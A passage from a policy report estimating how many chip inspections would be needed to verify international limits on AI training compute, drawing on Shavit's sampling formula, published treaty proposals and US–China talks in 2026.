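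But the owner still has to obtain chips equivalent to 10,000 H100s, which a registry could reveal, and needs leases, grid connections and staff at ten sites instead of one.

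## How many inspections would a limit on AI training need?

AI chips do not yet keep reliable logs of their work, and without them inspectors who visit a data centre can learn very little about what its chips were doing last month. If every AI chip kept such a log, inspectors could police a limit of 10^25 FLOP on training runs by checking about 154,000 chips a year, less than 1 percent of the world's stock. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require ten times as many checks. At 10^22 FLOP, inspectors would have to check almost half of all AI chips every month, and it would be simpler to monitor every chip continuously.

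### Shavit's formula

The method behind these numbers comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. In Shavit's scheme, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts the chip at random moments and takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory. The owner keeps the snapshot. The chip stores only a hash, a short code computed from the snapshot, so the owner cannot later present different parameters as the original snapshot.

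Inspectors draw chips at random from a registry. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner must then explain each hash with records of the training run that produced it. A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to prove a violation.

In each monitoring period, inspectors must check at least s chips, where

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tm)))] × Tm / T

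- p is the chance of catching a forbidden run
- H is the compute threshold in FLOP
- a is the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- T is the length of the run in days
- C is the total number of chips
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip takes per day
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so H/(aTC) is its share of all chips. The chance that a chip has taken at least one snapshot during the monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tm). Multiplying the two gives the chance that a randomly drawn chip holds evidence of the run. Taking logarithms then gives the number of draws needed to find such a chip with probability p. For p = 90 percent, this is close to the 2.3 × N/r rule for inspecting sites, with chips in place of sites.

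Shavit sets p at 90 percent, T and Tm at 30 days, and f at one snapshot every ten days, which gives each chip a 95 percent chance of holding a snapshot. He uses the speed of an H100 for each chip. The table shows his main results. The last three rows are projections for larger models trained the way Chinchilla was.

| Model | Training FLOP | Samples a year from 100,000 chips | Samples a year from 10 million chips |
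|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10^28 | more than these chips could train in 30 days | 58 |

A violator gains little by changing the length of a training run. Stretching it over 60 days instead of 30 halves the number of chips but gives inspectors two rounds of sampling, and Shavit finds that this improves the odds of escape by less than 5 percent. A shorter run leaves evidence on more chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,860 H100s for 30 days, and about 3,700 of them would hold a snapshot. Finishing in three days would take 38,600 chips, of which 26 percent, or about 10,000, would hold a snapshot.

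### What the formula assumes

Shavit assumes that a violator can use every chip at full speed, which raises the formula's estimate of how many checks are needed. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier for real training, a run would need two and a half times as many chips, and inspectors would need only about 40 percent as many checks.

In other respects the formula makes the inspectors' job look easier than it is. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could legally have stopped there. The formula therefore guarantees a 90 percent chance of detection only for runs of 2H FLOP or more. States that wanted the same chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP would have to set the legal limit at half that, which doubles the number of checks. Shavit doubts that exceeding the limit by less than a factor of two matters much, since models improve slowly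 with extra computing.

Snapshots also slow training, because a chip pauses to take one and the other chips in the run may have to wait for it. If owners negotiated the rate down to one snapshot every 100 days, a chip would hold evidence only 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need 3.7 times as many checks.

The most important assumption is that nobody has tampered with the logs. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, but he expects most attacks to leave damage that an inspector could see. He also concedes that some chips would have to stay outside the system at first, because AI chips also run jobs such as climate models and nobody has a reliable way to tell these from training. If 5 percent of 20.2 million H100-equivalents were exempt, those chips could together complete an unmonitored training run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven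 hours.

### The calculation for today's chips

In a footnote, Shavit estimated how many inspectors the world would need after several more years of growth. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP would then take 232,000 chip samples a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

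Ten million such chips equal 30 million H100s, so his guess was good. The earlier estimates put the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and roughly 33 million by mid-2026. The next table applies the formula to those estimates, with Shavit's other settings unchanged.

| Threshold | H100s needed for 30 days | Samples a year, 20.2 million | Samples a year, 33 million |
|---|---|---|---|
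| 10^27 FLOP | 386,000 | 1,530 | 2,510 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 38,600 | 15,400 | 25,200 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,860 | 154,000 | 252,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 386 | 1.54 million | 2.52 million |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 154 million | 252 million |

At Shavit's rate of work, the 10^25 row means 154 to 252 inspectors and the 10^24 row means 1,540 to 2,520.

Chips differ in speed, and a violator would need only 40 percent as many B200s as H100s. Inspectors can allow for this by making a chip's chance of selection proportional to its speed, much as the IAEA weights its samples by the amount of material in each item. The formula then works unchanged, with chips counted in H100-equivalents.

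Spreading the chips over more sites would not change the number of samples, but it would require more trips. At a threshold of 10^25 and a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, a site with 100,000 would have about 63 chips in the sample each month, which one visit could cover. A site with 1,000 would have one chip in the sample about every seven weeks. If the 3.36 million H100-equivalents outside China and the large named companies were all in sites of 1,000, they would account for a sixth of the samples but require about 19,000 trips a year, more than six times the IAEA's yearly total of verification activities. Shavit's alternative is for owners to ship the selected chips to a neutral inspection centre, which would also keep foreigners out of their buildings.

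With a limit of 10^22 FLOP, sampling no longer saves much work. Four H100s could finish such a run in a month, and the formula gives 7.6 checks per chip per year. If inspectors avoid checking the same chip twice in a month, the figure falls to just under six, which still means checking almost half of all chips every month.

The cost of sampling rises tenfold whenever the threshold falls tenfold. Continuous monitoring costs roughly the same at any threshold because it covers every chip. If monitoring a chip for a year cost as much as one inspection, monitoring would be cheaper than sampling at thresholds below about 8 × 10^22 FLOP. If it cost a tenth as much, it would be cheaper below about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is just under the threshold in the strictest ban that anyone has proposed in detail.

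### The thresholds in published proposals

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set thresholds. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans. The other three are by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, all from 2025. Some of the four also limit how fast a cluster may compute, and the table converts those limits into an equivalent number of H100 chips.

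| Proposal | Ban above | Monitoring or licence above | Limits on cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

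Lowering the limit on training compute by a factor of 1,000 raises the number of inspections needed by the same factor. For a stock of 20.2 million chips, policing a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would take about 1,500 samples a year, which two people could manage by Shavit's estimate, while a ban above 10^24 FLOP would take 1.5 million.

The disagreement comes from different views of the danger. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that a threshold set too high could be disastrous. Their ban would cover training on the scale used for some models that anyone can already download. They cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones at that scale. The draft also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on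 an existing model.

Better algorithms also weaken a fixed threshold over time. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability halves every year and the chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold. To catch the same capability, inspectors would need 5.2 times as many samples each year, rising from 154,000 to about 800,000 after one year and 4.2 million after two. They would still be checking only 3 percent of the chips, but the inspectorate would have to grow much faster than any arms control agency has.

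### Finding out what the chips are doing

A registry can show that a company has 50,000 chips in a certain building, but not whether they are training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or answering customers' questions, since all three jobs use the same hardware. Shavit points out that a harmful training run and a useful one may differ only in their code and data.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check that the chips really did the work their owner declared, and that this work complied with the rules. Separately, they have to check that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres.

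For declared work, the usual idea is to keep records and repeat part of the computation. The owner saves a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose a few intervals, rerun the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. The match cannot be exact because the hardware introduces small random differences. The rerun takes place on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides have vetted, so inspectors learn whether the records match without seeing the model or the data.

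This method, known as proof of learning, was designed to settle disputes about who trained a model. A government hiding a forbidden run is harder to guard against, because it knows the true records and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than it spent on the run. Researchers have already published forgeries that pass the original method's checks. An owner could also report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly started from scratch. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers produced by a known program, which would let them check the starting point.

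Another safeguard is to make owners commit to their data and settings before a run begins, when they can't yet know which snapshots the chips will take. Shavit notes that this is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during the run. This problem has become more serious since 2023, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training.

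Rerunning declared work cannot reveal work that the owner left out. To detect that, Baker and colleagues suggest sensors that measure things like power use. If the declared jobs should have used 80 megawatts and the site drew 100, some work is missing from the declaration. As with plutonium, this method's weakness is measurement error. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 5 percent could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months.

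Limits on the network make forbidden work difficult instead of detecting it. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one. If the links between small groups of chips are slow enough, the groups can still run models for customers but cannot train a large one efficiently. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such restrictions. Training methods that exchange less data, such as the one used for Covenant-72B, make these restrictions less effective. Inspectors could also attach devices called network taps, which record the traffic between chips so that a trusted computer can compare it with the declared work.

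Few of these tools are ready. When Baker and colleagues reviewed them in July 2025, AI chips commonly had some security features that verification could build on, because these also protect customers against hackers. Suitable network taps and power sensors still had to be designed or found among existing products, and nobody had a reliable test for forged training records. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get round the technical methods until research had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence need no new technology, but the researchers are unsure how well these work.

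The position had not changed fundamentally by 24 November 2026, when the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song et al., 2026). The paper says that some available mechanisms are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will take further research and testing.

### Fewer places to watch

If nobody can yet trust the logs, people have to watch the chips, so the number of sites matters a great deal. The MIRI draft would reduce that number by moving chips into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside them. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the chips in these facilities, but technical methods would gradually replace the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten add that hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify would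 stay switched off. Of the many plans they compare, only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips in monitored facilities.

The limit of 16 fits the draft's other thresholds fairly well. At 40 percent efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. But they could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so runs that legally need approval could still take place in an office, where satellites would not detect them.

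If the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents moved into centres of 200,000 each, there would be about 100 sites, compared with the 1,300 nuclear sites and 5,000 chemical sites open to inspection. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The same continuous presence at 100 centres would take 3,000 inspectors, roughly ten times as many as the IAEA has. But each centre would have a single power supply that inspectors could watch and someone could cut in an emergency.

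Consolidation has drawbacks too. Universities and companies would lose their own clusters, and a few very large centres would be obvious targets in a war. A government that expelled the inspectors would have a large amount of computing power in one place, ready to use. Consolidation also would not move chips that their owners never declared.

A high threshold reduces the number of sites to inspect without moving any chips. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 30 days takes almost a million H100s at realistic efficiency, and very few sites have that many. Even if the run were spread over 20 campuses, each would need about 48,000 H100s, enough to require cooling equipment that satellites can usually see. This is by far the cheapest option and the easiest for companies to accept. But it permits everything below the threshold, including models that in a few years may be as capable as those it was meant to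 prevent.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose leaving the sites where they are and monitoring them remotely. A new organisation would work with industry in the way the OPCW does, using technology modelled on the test ban's monitoring network. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with voluntary reports from operators. Inspectors would routinely visit only the largest facilities, and would visit others when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked.

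The number of inspections depends on the false-alarm rate. If the network monitored 20,000 data centres and flagged 1 percent of them a year, inspectors would make 200 extra visits, about as many as the OPCW makes to industrial sites each year. If it flagged 10 percent, they would make 2,000. Nobody has tested such a network, so the rate is unknown. The proposed data would also show more about how much computing a site does than about what kind. An undeclared training run at a busy commercial data centre might cause no anomaly, and operators who break the rules would be unlikely to volunteer evidence.

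Remote monitoring would therefore suit an agreement with a high threshold, where size alone is suspicious, but it would be much too coarse for the MIRI draft's thresholds.

### How far the optimists are right

Baker's 2023 review of nuclear verification concluded that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on large-scale AI development to a level that nuclear arms control had managed. The preparations include secure and affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing secrets, and a first, incomplete inspection system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis.

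Two years later, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They described the layers as largely independent and found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. If each layer had only a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, six independent layers would together have a 98 percent chance. But some layers could fail for the same reason. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies all need someone who knows about the violation and is willing to talk. If the six layers amounted to three independent ones, the chance would be 88 percent.

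Their confidence also applies only to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40 percent efficiency perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the assessment supports a limit near 10^25 FLOP much better than one at 10^22.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) covers an unusually wide range of measures. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, it includes nine of the 15 kinds of control on known facilities, from inspectors and cameras to cryptographic proof of training. It also covers checks on chip factories and several ways to look for hidden sites. It does not set a compute threshold, which makes the analysis useful for many possible agreements but leaves the number of checks undetermined. Sampling at 10^22 takes about 100,000 times as many checks as at 10^27.

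The most serious objection is probably that inspections could expose secrets. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, and it may be worth billions of dollars. Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about limits on military AI rest partly on how much inspectors would learn. Hashes, trusted clusters and neutral inspection centres are designed to limit this, and if they worked, an inspector would learn much less than one who walks around a chemical plant. Until they work, the only thorough method is to put foreign inspectors beside the chips, as the MIRI draft proposes, and the draft lists leaks of sensitive information among its risks. Network taps raise the same concern, because a device with access to all the traffic in a data centre would be an excellent spying tool. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet every device.

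The cost could be modest or prohibitive depending on the method. Shavit thinks companies would accept an overhead of 1 percent of spending on training much more readily than one of 20 percent. For a data centre that costs $38 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for one gigawatt, these percentages would come to $380 million and $7.6 billion. Replacing chips that turn out to be insecure would cost extra.

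Recruiting and keeping even 252 inspectors looks hard. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits its staff to seven years. Still, paying each inspector $1 million a year would cost $252 million, which governments that take the risk seriously could afford. Most inspectors would not need to be AI researchers. Technicians could check serial numbers and look for damaged seals, and only those who examine training records would need rare skills.

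Speed is a harder problem. The rules for chemical inspections have needed little change since 1997, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Sampling is also slow compared with training. Shavit's system is designed to catch a run within 30 days of its end, but 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days. By the time inspectors find a snapshot, the owner may have copied the model to places the inspectors will never see. Inspectors can sample continuously and act when a run reaches a fraction of the threshold, as Shavit suggests, but that requires more checks and helps only with slow runs. Sampling can deter a government that fears exposure, but it can't stop one that mainly wants the model and is prepared to be caught.

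The optimists therefore have a good case if the limit is 10^25 FLOP or higher, verifiers know about the chips, and there are several years for technical work before the limit starts. If the limit were much lower, or had to start next year, governments would have to accept either foreign inspectors in their data centres or much less certainty.

### US–China talks in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety but have not publicly discussed a limit on training or any inspections. A dialogue on AI was among the main results of the May 2026 Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The paper warns that competition between the two countries leaves the talks vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security.

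On 28 July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (amodo, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*). The article argues that verification technology would let the US and China slow down without having to trust each other. That month, Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) recommended a more modest approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel".

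The governments have also started small. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the talks left out controls on chip exports. This omission made the subject easier to discuss but set aside the hardware that a verifiable limit would have to cover. Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In mid-November the warning system was still not working, and VOA (2026) reported that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. They also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced AI systems.

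Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not start major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still had to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

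That promise would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. Whether an officer makes a decision or only approves a machine's recommendation depends on procedures inside a military headquarters. Counting chips or measuring computation would not reveal which is happening, satellites could not detect it, and no government would let a rival's inspectors watch.

A limit on training would give verifiers something to measure, but the politics are unfavourable. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
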